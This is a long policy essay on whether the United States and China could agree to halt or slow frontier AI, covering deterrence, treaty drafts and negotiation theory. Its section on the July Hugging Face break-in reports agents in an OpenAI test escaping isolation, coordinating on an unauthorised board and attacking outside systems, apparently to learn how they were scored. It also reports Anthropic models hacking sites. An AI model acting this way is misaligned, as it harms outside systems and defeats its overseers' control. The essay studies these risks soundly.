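The Institute for Progress suggests that distillation helps explain why sixteen times the compute gives American laboratories such a short lead. It estimates that the lead would be about 13 months if Chinese laboratories worked entirely alone, and that distillation from American models cuts it roughly in half, to six and a half months, which is close to Epoch AI's average. If this is right, the lead depends partly on how well American companies guard their models, and it could grow. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that tighter rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation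 might widen the gap to nine months.

### What a lead can buy

If the lead is only three months, the United States would lose it during even a short unilateral pause. With a lead of more than a year, American laboratories could stop for several months to work on safety and still be ahead when they resumed. Amodei wants to widen the lead because he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

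In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that Washington would ever use such a lead to slow down. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, heard from several people there that stricter controls would make the United States comfortable enough to slow down, but none of them could clearly say how large a lead would be enough. Qian concludes that the obstacle is largely psychological, because people afraid of losing will always find some area, such as energy or robots, where China seems to be catching up. This is a fair challenge to Amodei's plan, but it matters less to Trump and Bessent, who want the lead for its own sake.

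Chinese companies' use of distillation also complicates the claim that a pause helps the follower. If American companies paused, Chinese companies could keep copying American models only until they caught up. To go further, they would have to rely on their own research and a much smaller stock of chips. If only the United States paused, it would probably still lose its lead, but China might take considerably longer to build one of its own.

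Whether a lead of months could be decisive is harder to settle. The Asia Society report argues that AI has no finish line at which one country wins, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. If so, Bessent exaggerates the stakes, and the United States risks less by agreeing to a limit than he fears. Others expect AI to speed up AI research, making each month of lead worth more than the last. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed in July that Kimi K3 was about six months behind but added that "the months are denser now". If that continues, a seven-month lead could become overwhelming, which would give the United States a strong reason to keep it and China a strong reason to prevent it.

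### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, starts from that second reason. The three call their theory mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reconstructs the argument and weighs the objections to it. With the United States in the lead, it goes like this:

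1. American developers approach superintelligence well ahead of everyone else. Once AI can do AI research, a small lead could quickly grow into a military advantage that no other country could resist.
2. China sees this coming and expects to lose its independence. It would be no safer if the Americans lost control of their system, because a runaway superintelligence would threaten both countries.
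3. China disrupts the American project, beginning with cyberattacks on training runs and data centres. If those fail, it could cut cables, damage power connections or, at the extreme, fire missiles.
4. The United States gives up its bid because it doesn't want a major war.
5. Both governments can foresee all this, so neither makes such a bid in the first place.

The roles could be reversed. Delaney thinks Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage a leader, because Russia can't hope to compete. Some people in both countries already say things that fit the first steps. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to NDTV Profit. He named China's control over rare earths as the means, which would put economic pressure on the United States without sabotage.

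Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this standoff to arise by itself, and they think governments should make it more stable, because it would let the two powers develop AI slowly and at a similar pace.

### Where deterrence could fail

The theory requires each side to see the other's progress in time. Delaney thinks China probably would, because American laboratories are unlikely to keep its spies out and because AI would probably take months or years to improve itself to superintelligence. But progress could be too fast for China to react, or too slow for the United States ever to gain a lead worth attacking. A sudden advance in algorithms could also surprise everyone. Influential people in China are also more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of model can lead to superintelligence, so China might watch the right laboratory without understanding the significance of its work.

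China's threat also has to be believable. Critics point out that a bid for superintelligence, unlike a nuclear strike, has no clear starting point. The United States could add data centres and enlarge training runs a little at a time, never giving China an obvious moment to act. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which drones or jets a NATO country would shoot down, but it would probably send more if it knew that none would be shot down. China could also make its limits clear by starting with minor sabotage and increasing the pressure.

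Another objection is that China may prefer keeping up to sabotaging American data centres. If Chinese companies remain about seven months behind, and Chinese spies can steal a finished model, Beijing has little reason to risk a war. The threat of sabotage is therefore most believable when the American lead is large and growing. Sabotage might also fail, since developers could move training underground or spread it across many sites. Delaney replies that compute is concentrated in relatively few places today, and that hiding or hardening it would take so much time and money that China could catch up.

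The greatest danger is that sabotage would escalate. Nuclear powers have avoided major wars with each other, and a Chinese attack on American soil would put that record at risk. Data centres also serve the ordinary economy and the armed forces, so an attack meant only to delay one project could look like the start of a war. American leaders might refuse to back down for fear of looking weak. Delaney thinks most Americans would rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate the world, and that China could make it easier for the United States to back down by offering to restrain its own laboratories as well.

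Even a superintelligence might be unable to disable every nuclear weapon, because governments can keep their command systems off any network. If dozens of China's warheads survived, China could still deter an attack and would have less to fear from an American lead.

Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to be disempowered, a 60% chance that it would then carry out sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Together, these imply about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one researcher's judgments, but the theory requires every step to happen, and even if each had an 80% chance, the whole sequence would happen only about half the time.

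MAIM also conflicts with the policy of staying ahead, so a government can't fully pursue both. A country protecting a lead should guard its models from spies and its data centres from attack, whereas MAIM requires leaving both somewhat exposed so that sabotage remains possible. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the strongest level of cybersecurity for AI projects and want data centres built far from cities and military bases so that an attack would kill fewer people. Amodei and Bessent want to make American models harder to steal or copy, which would also make it harder for China to see what the United States was building.

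Deterrence does not remove the need for an agreement either. In Delaney's best outcome, the threat of sabotage leads the two powers to negotiate a long joint slowdown. They would need verification, because otherwise either might suspect the other of a secret breakout and rush to break out first. MAIM may get governments to negotiate, but the slowdown it is supposed to produce would face most of the same problems as a treaty.

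### What would prove this view wrong

People who rely on a lead should change their minds if the gap closes despite the controls meant to preserve it. Washington tightened those controls in November. If Chinese models are only two or three months behind on broad measures a year later, the United States can't count on a lead. The case for relying on a lead would also fail if a leading American model caused a disaster at home, since being ahead would then have been the source of the harm. Amodei's version faces a stricter test. If the lead grows past a year and American laboratories still don't slow down, the lead isn't providing the safety he wants from it.

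MAIM would be wrong if one power made an open bid for superintelligence and its rival let it continue. Something like this may already be happening. In June Anthropic warned that AI systems might design and train their own successors within two years, and American companies have kept building stronger models since. In response, Beijing has publicly complained about containment and defended its industry's right to grow. Governments don't announce plans for sabotage, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that China either doesn't expect to be disempowered or doesn't yet intend to fight to prevent it. The theory would fail more dangerously if China did attack and the United States retaliated or moved its training underground.

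## The view that the two powers can agree on a verified halt or slowdown

Many supporters of a halt or slowdown agree with Scott Bessent that superintelligence would bring overwhelming power, but they doubt that anyone could control it. A system able to defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's if it escaped, so each government would have a selfish reason to stop, as long as it could check that the other had stopped too.

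### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this argument as a game between two countries. Each can race to superintelligence or pause to make its work as safe as possible. In the game, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of a disaster on this scale.

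The table simplifies the game to two evenly matched countries. It uses illustrative scores: a country gets 100 points for coming first safely and none for coming second safely, and each country loses 400 if there is a loss of control. A country that races always beats one that pauses, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. Each cell gives one country's average score if racing were perfectly safe, followed by its average score with the 15% risk.

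| One country's choice | Its rival pauses | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 50 if racing is safe, 50 with the risk | 0 if racing is safe, −60 with the risk |
| Race | 100 if racing is safe, 25 with the risk | 50 if racing is safe, −17.5 with the risk |

If racing is safe, it is the dominant choice, meaning it gives the better result whatever the rival does. Once the risk is included, a country that races against a paused rival has an 85% chance of gaining 100 points and a 15% chance of a catastrophe in which it loses 400, for an average of 25. It would get 50 by pausing too. If its rival races, though, it should still race, because pausing would expose it to the same catastrophe with no chance of winning. Each country therefore wants to do whatever the other does, and the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause.

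The result also depends on how bad a loss of control would be. If each country lost only 100 points, racing would again be dominant, even though both would do better if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which people who think a limit is hopeless usually have in mind. If the loss is 400 points, a country starts to prefer a joint pause once it puts the risk above 10%. If it thinks losing control would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, a risk of about 4.5% is enough. With the risk fixed at 15%, it starts to prefer a joint pause when losing control is about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good.

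In their fuller model, Roussel and colleagues let one country be ahead and allow for doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. They find that moderate doubt and a smaller benefit from coming first both make pausing more attractive. If the expected harm is high enough, a country should pause even while its rival races, because it might still be the first to build a safe system.

A lead makes agreement harder. Suppose the United States would have an 80% chance of coming first after a joint pause. It would expect 80 points and China only 20, but China could expect 25 by racing while the United States paused. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. An agreement that gave both countries even odds would remove China's temptation to race, since each would then expect 50 points. The United States would still do far better than the 8 points it could expect if both raced. On these numbers,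 the leader gains by giving up its lead in return for the follower's restraint, which is the opposite of current American policy.

The calculation depends on what the presidents believe, not on what researchers say in surveys. President Trump has called the warnings a hoax, so for him the first number in each cell applies and racing is the obvious choice. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is spreading, and cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll shows that a president could find public support for a pause, but not that either president wants one.

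Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion without putting a number on the risk. Like people who want to race, they assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect themselves. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up and nobody would gain such an advantage. The case for racing therefore depends on a sudden leap in ability, which is also when developers would be most likely to lose control. Rivals who saw the leap coming might attack first. Even if an American project succeeded, the few people in charge would have enough power at home to threaten the country's democracy.

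This argument is aimed at officials such as Bessent, who think losing the race would be fatal. It does not persuade someone who thinks superintelligence would be decisive but easy to control, as nuclear weapons have mostly been. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, answered that comparison in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He said that people are vastly worse at controlling AI than at controlling their own nuclear weapons, and that a president can't use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator of the United States but might be able to do so with a superintelligence.

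Katzke and Futerman's conclusion also depends on what each government expects of the other. If Washington is sure that Beijing will race regardless, then by Katzke and Futerman's reasoning it should race too. They think inspections could prevent this, partly because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That distinction was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, when companies train frontier models and serve paying customers on the same chips.

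### A draft treaty for a halt

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written the full text of a treaty for a halt that might last decades. The United States and China would form an executive council, which could later admit other members. A technical body under the council would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the rules, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could change a compute threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

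Putting two countries in charge would allow quick decisions, which matter in a field that changes month by month. Other members would have to obey rules they had no vote on, although the council could invite some of them to its discussions. This would not satisfy Cai Cuihong, who wants developing countries to help govern AI. Taiwan would need a special arrangement, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying the one under which it already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the nuclear treaty.

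The draft limits training to 10²⁴ FLOP for new models and a tenth of that for further training of existing ones, since extra training can add a lot of ability to a finished model. Anyone running more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) or their equivalent would have to keep them in a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 would need about two years at full speed to reach the limit for new models. Training runs large enough to need approval could use only methods on an official list, so a new method in one of them would be evidence of banned research.

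Countries that stayed out of the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If any country worked towards superintelligence anyway, the members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the work directly. Against a small state, this would resemble past efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If the offender were the United States or China, it would be close to the sabotage on which MAIM relies, though the treaty would have defined the offence in advance. Scher and colleagues want strict enforcement because they think a single superintelligence could kill everyone, whereas the nuclear non-proliferation treaty has survived several failures, including North Korea's bomb.

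The treaty's proponents concede that it would end the United States' lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and give governments new powers to watch researchers. But they argue that a successful private project could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in existence, which they consider a much greater threat to freedom.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once. They propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. This resembles the approach of people who favour small agreements, except that the final goal is fixed from the start. They also see a risk in moving slowly, because chips will spread and governments may build secret data centres. Once someone has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm, limiting further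 training will not be enough, and inspectors will also have to control how people use existing models.

### Plan A: a slowdown with a timetable

The AI Futures Project would rather slow development than stop it for decades. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, tells the story of a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the deal Plan A and says it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, sets out its timetable:

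- **2029:** The United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Both declare their large holdings of chips and admit each other's inspectors. All new training stops, but existing models keep serving customers.
- **2030:** Research resumes under shared rules, and developers have to publish almost all of it.
- **2035:** AI matches the best human experts in every field. The parties stop making it more capable and use it to work out how to make stronger systems safe.
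- **2040:** Regulators gradually allow work towards superintelligence.

The count of chips starts with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100s or their equivalent. Within a year, it covers every company with more than about 2,800. Inspectors compare sales records with satellite images, and both governments offer cash and amnesty to people who report unrecorded chips. By the end, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the scenario, similarly estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two sides could find 98.5% of existing chips.

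That would be a great improvement on what is known now. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, and China has about a tenth of the world's, they account for roughly 3% of the world total. The share may be smaller by 2029 because the world will have many more chips, but the inspectors would still have to find most of the smuggled ones.

The two countries would move the chips they found into data centres that both could audit, fitted with devices to show whether anyone was secretly training a model. Alexander says the devices would take one or two years to develop. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first set would cost several billion dollars, and monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre. Scher and colleagues would create an international body to run their treaty. Under Plan A, each government would instead regulate its own companies while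 the other watched.

The two designs differ most over research. Scher and colleagues would ban work on better general-purpose methods, while Plan A would publish it. The AI Futures Project reasons that rivals and outside experts could then spot dangerous work, and that companies in many countries could catch up, leaving nobody with a monopoly. One critic commenting on the group's announcement objected that researchers who share ideas freely will probably find a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The AI Futures Project replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that it was open to stricter rules if they had political support. Another commenter saw a danger in secrecy because, if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could use it without the other finding out.

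The group thinks China would accept Plan A because it shares many American fears and is losing the race, so it would gain from an enforced tie. The proposed split of compute still favors the United States, which would get 35% to China's 20%, with the remaining 45% going to the rest of the world. China's present share would double and America's would fall by half, which is a large concession for an American president to offer. But after years of complaining about containment, China would have to accept little more than half as much compute as its rival.

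### What the plan's authors expect

The authors think Plan A is unlikely to happen. Five of them put the chance of something like it at 3% to 15%, according to Hamamoto, while Rodriguez and Cox give a range of 5% to 20%. The same five put the chance of a race at close to full speed at 25% to 50%. Even if the two powers made the deal, the authors think it would have about an even chance of collapsing or becoming much weaker before 2040.

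They recommend it anyway because they think the alternatives are worse. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimates that Plan A would give humanity a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, compared with 25% for the race. He has little confidence in the exact numbers because they are judgments about unprecedented events, but Plan A would remain the better choice even if both estimates were far off. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the deal would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe.

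The authors also say that an indefinite halt might be better than Plan A. They prefer a slowdown because they expect a halt to break down within about a decade, leaving researchers knowing less about how to make AI safe when the race resumes. Scher and colleagues are less willing to rely on somewhat smarter systems to solve the problem, because those systems might be unsafe. Someone who expects a treaty to last and alignment to be very hard should therefore prefer the halt.

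### Milder proposals for pacing

Many employees of AI companies want their government to be able to slow AI development, without committing it to do so. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. IFP wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification methods and joint guidelines for periods of rapid progress. This work would lead directly towards a limit, which the incident channel and the promise about military operations do only in part.

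In Plan A, the deal with China comes before serious regulation at home. By August, the AI Futures Project had concluded that it might be better to reverse the order. It suggested four kinds of rule for American companies:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies could use their chips only to serve customers with existing models.
- **Fixed shares of compute.** For example, companies would have to devote 70% to customers and 25% to safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable.
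- **A delay on automated research.** Companies could use an AI system to help build its successors only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier.
- **A cap on risk.** Independent assessors with full access to a company would estimate the danger, and the company would have to keep it below, say, a 1% chance of an existential disaster each month.

The group argues that these rules would slow China as well, because Chinese companies build partly on American models. Washington could tighten them if Beijing adopted similar rules and relax them if Beijing sped up. This would let the two governments slow down together without first negotiating a treaty, although each would still need to check what the other was doing.

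Even the group thinks acting alone would have limited value for the United States. In an example with rough numbers, it supposes that a race at full speed would carry a 75% risk of an AI takeover and that American rules could cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. To reduce the risk much further, American companies would have to slow down by more than their lead allowed, so they would need China to slow down too.

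Dario Amodei's plan has the same constraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September 2026 essay that Beijing's newspapers attacked, he wanted to secure the American lead before negotiating. The second part, published in November, calls for laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing, and for government power to block dangerous training. Amodei rejects a general pause, but he would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait is at most a third as long as the AI Futures Project's nine months, and it fits within a lead of six to eight months. This makes it easier to defend in Washington, but people who think safety research needs years would gain little from it.

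### The politics these plans need

The most common objection to the larger plans is that they assume the political change they need. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, accepts that the United States and China could cooperate and that large data centres are relatively easy to observe. But being able to see a data centre doesn't make a government willing to restrict it. Friedman's best example is Plan A's proposal for mutually assured compute destruction. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that if the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its chips rather than let the other seize them. Friedman objects that this treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests, and thinks such exposed sites would tempt each side to strike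 first or to destroy valuable equipment in a false alarm.

A reader's comment under the announcement of *AI 2040* questions the story's assumption that American politicians will see AI and China as a single issue by 2028. The reader thinks most politicians treat them separately. Voters who feared AI might demand that the government take over the AI companies, which a president could do without a deal with Beijing. A government that owned the companies might then race harder, so growing fear of AI would not necessarily lead to a limit.

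The authors recommend Plan A but give low odds that governments will adopt it. They are more confident that the rest of the world would join a deal once it existed, though Friedman criticises their claim that this would be "surprisingly easy". According to Alexander, they deliberately wrote a story in which the United States makes only good decisions while other countries behave as they normally would. He hopes that a government facing a crisis will turn to a plan that already exists. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will was missing in 2025, but think leaders would act if they understood the danger.

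This is a good argument for writing the plans in advance, since a government in a crisis would have little time to draft them. It is weaker evidence that leaders would choose a limit. China's minister of state security has already listed the risks of AI, yet Beijing still puts development first. Leaders would also have to believe that their own projects could escape their control, and that their rival would stop if they stopped.

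They may also have little time to reach that view. Kokotajlo thinks it about as likely as not that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. The deal is meant to prevent that, but Plan A begins in 2029, which may be too late. The AI Futures Project thinks Washington could impose the domestic rules today with almost no preparation.

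## Whether the two governments are ready to bargain

Supporters of a halt or slowdown have written detailed plans, but neither government has taken one up. In *Ripeness*, the political scientist William Zartman (2000) describes two explanations of why rivals settle a conflict. The first is that someone proposes a fair compromise. The second, which Zartman favors, is that the time is right. On this view, rivals negotiate seriously only when their attempts to win have failed and continuing the conflict is too painful. They then often take up a proposal that has been around for years. If Zartman is right, improving Plan A and the draft treaty won't get the two presidents to negotiate.

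### What makes a conflict ripe

Zartman defines a conflict as ripe for negotiation when both sides believe they are in a mutually hurting stalemate, a deadlock that neither can win and that hurts both, though perhaps for different reasons. Both must also see a way out. Each must think that they could negotiate a solution and that the other side would make concessions in return for its own, even if neither has a solution in mind yet.

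A recent, narrowly avoided or impending catastrophe makes ripeness more likely because it shows the parties how much worse things could get, though Zartman doesn't consider it essential. He originally also required each side to have a valid spokesman, a leader who can speak for it and make it keep an agreement. He later dropped this from the definition because, unlike the other two elements, it concerns how a side is organised rather than what it believes. He still thinks productive negotiations need such leaders.

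El Salvador's civil war shows how the conditions for bargaining can develop. In November 1989 the rebels launched their largest offensive and entered the capital, but they could not overthrow the government or start a popular uprising. The government's supporters learned that the army could not protect them. Alvaro de Soto, who mediated for the United Nations, thought this was when both sides began to see that neither could win.

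The two sides' beliefs matter more than the facts. Leaders are in a stalemate if they think they are stuck, even on weak evidence, but not if they still expect to win, even when every outsider sees a stalemate. Estimates of the American lead therefore affect whether the AI race is ripe for negotiation only if they change what President Trump and President Xi expect.

Ripeness is necessary for serious negotiations but doesn't guarantee them, because the parties may fail to act on it. Rivals can also hold talks without being ready to settle, perhaps to rest and rearm or to satisfy people pressing them to talk. So a US–China dialogue on AI is by itself weak evidence that the two governments are ready to bargain.

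A painful stalemate may bring rivals to negotiate, but Zartman doubts that it can produce a lasting settlement. During the talks, negotiators have to turn the vague way out of the conflict into a mutually enticing opportunity, a deal that offers both sides a better future than the conflict does. *Ripeness revisited* (Zartman, 2007) describes the stalemate as the push into negotiations and the way out as the pull. An attractive deal might in principle be enough to start talks, but Zartman found very few examples, one of which was the opening of the Madrid peace process on the Middle East in the early 1990s.

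Richard Haass, an American diplomat and scholar, lists four conditions: time pressure, a suitable balance of power, a formula both sides can accept and a process both can accept. The last is a useful addition because two governments might want the same deal but disagree about who should negotiate it and where. Zartman objects that the list blurs the difference between being ready to negotiate and reaching agreement. Rivals who already have an acceptable formula have done much of the negotiating that ripeness is supposed to make possible.

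In *Whither Ripeness Theory?*, the psychologist Dean Pruitt considers each side's readiness to negotiate separately. His readiness theory says that this depends on a government's motivation to end the conflict and its optimism that negotiation will succeed. Both can vary in strength, whereas Zartman's conditions are either present or absent. Pruitt thinks readiness theory fits more historical cases and also helps explain why parties make concessions and keep agreements.

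The distinction is useful for AI because different events would affect motivation and confidence. A frightening accident could make Washington more motivated to seek a limit without making it more confident that China would comply. Better inspection technology could increase its confidence but not its motivation. Cantekin (2016) suggests first using readiness theory to understand each party, then ripeness theory to see whether both are ready at the same time.

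### Recognising ripeness before talks succeed

Critics complain that people often decide whether a conflict was ripe only after seeing whether talks succeeded. Used this way, the theory can never be wrong, because any failure can be explained by saying the mediator came too early. Kleiboer's *Ripeness of Conflict* (1994) examines the versions put forward by Zartman, Haass and Stephen Stedman. Kleiboer prefers to speak of the parties' willingness to settle, but Zartman replies that this leaves out the stalemate that is supposed to cause that willingness.

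Stedman used ripeness theory to explain the negotiations that turned Rhodesia into Zimbabwe, but he wanted a stricter definition of ripeness. He compared it to an American judge's remark about pornography, "I know it when I see it." In *When Can Conflicts Be Resolved?*, O'Kane (2006) uses the Northern Ireland peace process to argue that the theory can't predict when a conflict will be ripe, because both the theory and the information needed to apply it are too subjective.

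Zartman replies that researchers can look for signs of ripeness before any talks begin. Leaders may say that the conflict hurts, that they are stuck or that they can't bear further escalation, and researchers can compare these statements with casualties and costs. He concedes that the theory can only identify what a ripe moment requires, not predict when one will arrive. Looking for signs beforehand answers the charge of circular reasoning, but it is still difficult because a leader who feels the pain has good reason to hide it from an opponent.

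Mooradian and Druckman (1999), in *Hurting Stalemate or Mediation?*, tried to measure the stalemate from events. They recorded nearly 4,000 events from 1990 through 1995 in the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory that Armenia and Azerbaijan both claimed, and scored each from −3 for serious violence to +3 for a major step towards peace. Violence did not change significantly after any of six attempts at mediation, but it did after the intense fighting between April 1993 and February 1994. This supports Zartman, although it is only one war, and heavy fighting can also die down because armies are exhausted.

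*Evaluating "Ripeness" and "Hurting Stalemate" in Mediated International Conflicts* (Schrodt, Yilmaz and Gerner, 2003) compared four conflicts: Israel and Lebanon, Israel and the Palestinians, the former Yugoslavia, and the wars in Liberia and Sierra Leone. The researchers used software to sort news reports from 1979 to 2002 into types of event, giving them 154 to 284 months of data per conflict. They reasoned that if a hurting stalemate leads to talks and talks relieve it, a good measure of the stalemate should be high before negotiations and low afterwards.

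The amount of conflict did not follow this pattern, because it was high before talks and stayed high after them. The change in conflict fit it better. This measure of escalation was the total over six months minus the total for a six-month period that began eight months earlier. It peaked at about the time of negotiations in the Lebanese and Yugoslav cases, 12 to 14 months before them in the Palestinian case, and only afterwards in West Africa. In all four conflicts it fell significantly after talks, usually within 8 to 12 months.

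Schrodt and his co-researchers called the results "a mixed success". Recorded cooperation fell after negotiations, probably because journalists lose interest when the shooting stops. The signal can also come a year before talks in one conflict and after them in another, so it is a poor guide to timing. Still, the results suggest that rivals react more to a situation that is getting worse than to one that is steadily bad. If the same is true of AI, one sharp increase in harm might do more to get governments to negotiate than a long series of minor incidents.

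However, a shock may not produce a lasting agreement. In *Moments of Opportunity*, Greig (2001) found that the conditions for short-term success in mediation between enduring rivals differed significantly from those that improved the relationship later. Two frightened governments might agree to a pause of a few weeks without getting any closer to a limit that would last for years.

### Applying a theory of war to a technology race

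Both governments expect to gain wealth and military power by continuing the AI race, whereas the two sides in a war lose soldiers and money while they wait to negotiate. Most of the harm that critics fear from AI lies in the future. Zartman sees it as a weakness of his theory that, if rivals need to feel pain before they negotiate, preventive diplomacy has poor prospects and anyone who wants to make a conflict ripe for negotiation may have to make it worse first. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone can't accept waiting for a catastrophe before governments negotiate.

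South Africa offers some hope that two sides will negotiate to avoid a future disaster. Zartman says its government and the opponents of apartheid negotiated between 1990 and 1994 because both foresaw a disaster, and he contrasts this with talks that begin because of present casualties. But South Africans had lived through decades of violent conflict and could easily imagine more of it. Nobody has seen an AI system take over a country, which makes that disaster easier to dismiss.

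Zartman also describes how pain changes the game rivals think they are playing from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the worst result for both is that neither swerves. A driver who is sure the other won't swerve should swerve, but in the AI game described earlier, a country that expects its rival to race should race too. Fear alone would therefore do less to start negotiations over AI than pain does in a game of chicken. Each government would also need some reason to believe that the other would stop racing.

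Pressure can also make a party more stubborn. When Iran held American hostages from 1979 to 1981, Washington expected pressure to make a deal more attractive, but Iran's leaders took it as a reason to hold out. American chip controls may be having a similar effect on China. The H200 is the best Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence, but Bessent says they have ordered few because China is trying to build its own, according to TechRadar. So far, the controls seem to have done more to encourage Beijing to become independent of American chips than to negotiate over AI.

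### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In debates about AI, a warning shot is an accident alarming enough to make governments act before something worse happens. The best candidate so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an OpenAI cybersecurity test with agents that were supposed to be isolated. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that those that joined the attack seemed to do so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

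Anthropic also disclosed in July that internal models had hacked outside sites, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Both companies stopped training new models, then mostly resumed after strengthening safeguards. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Hugging Face attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. The Center, a Washington think tank that favours talks on slowing AI, wanted American officials to open the September dialogue by briefing their Chinese counterparts on the attack and answering their questions.

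The break-in probably affected what the two governments talked about. Before the September meeting, the United States wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks by AI and suggested that American and Chinese laboratories police themselves and share information. The presidents then agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. But the break-in came too late to have caused their decision in May to hold talks, or the 2 June executive order that began Washington's "voluntary framework" for new American models.

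The July attack may also have influenced how Washington supervises its own companies. On 3 December the White House met six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to discuss an AI accord they had signed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to announce how they would stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. The second commitment closely matches what happened in July, though the White House did not say that the attack was the reason.

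Neither government became willing to limit development. On 8 September, Bessent ruled out a pause. Around the start of that month, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, asked in a post why Washington wanted China to restrict its models before Washington had investigated American companies such as Anthropic. The break-in fitted both governments' positions. Beijing could treat it as an American problem because the agents and the victim were American, and Washington could treat it as a security failure that better safeguards would prevent. An incident is more likely to lead to negotiations over a limit if no single company can plausibly promise to fix the cause.

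### The conditions in late 2026

On the public evidence, the two governments are not ready to bargain over a limit. They have leaders who can speak for them and a place to talk, but neither appears to believe it is in a hurting stalemate, and neither expects the other to stop.

The two governments don't talk as if they are in a stalemate, though an outsider might see one because China is only months behind despite years of chip controls. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump said after the Shenzhen summit in November that the United States was leading "by a lot". China is investing in its own chips, which suggests that it expects its position to improve. If each government still has a promising way to win, it has little reason to give that up in a negotiation.

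There is also little sign that competition hurts enough to push the two governments to bargain. Trump said that he would accept "reasonable" regulation, but not if it destroyed trillions of dollars of value, so the harm he had in mind came from regulation rather than competition. VOA reported that in Shenzhen he also called the technology "almost completely good", though he added that it had some bad elements and that "we have to be careful".

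Beijing may have a stronger motive to bargain. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI could cause enough chaos to threaten the Communist Party's rule, and that the Party probably worries more about a rushed American model than about Chinese ones. In September Xi said in Washington that AI must always remain under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But if Beijing thinks the danger comes mainly from American laboratories, it will want the Americans to make most of the concessions.

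People close to the technology have given the two leaders many warnings of catastrophe. In September, ABC News reported, an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at the company's risk-taking, and a senior safety researcher there put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at 10%. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who proposed the deterrence theory MAIM with two others, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence. Such warnings could prepare leaders to recognise a catastrophe coming, as South Africa's leaders did. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a disaster, but that they value AI so much for global competition that it is very difficult for them to act together.

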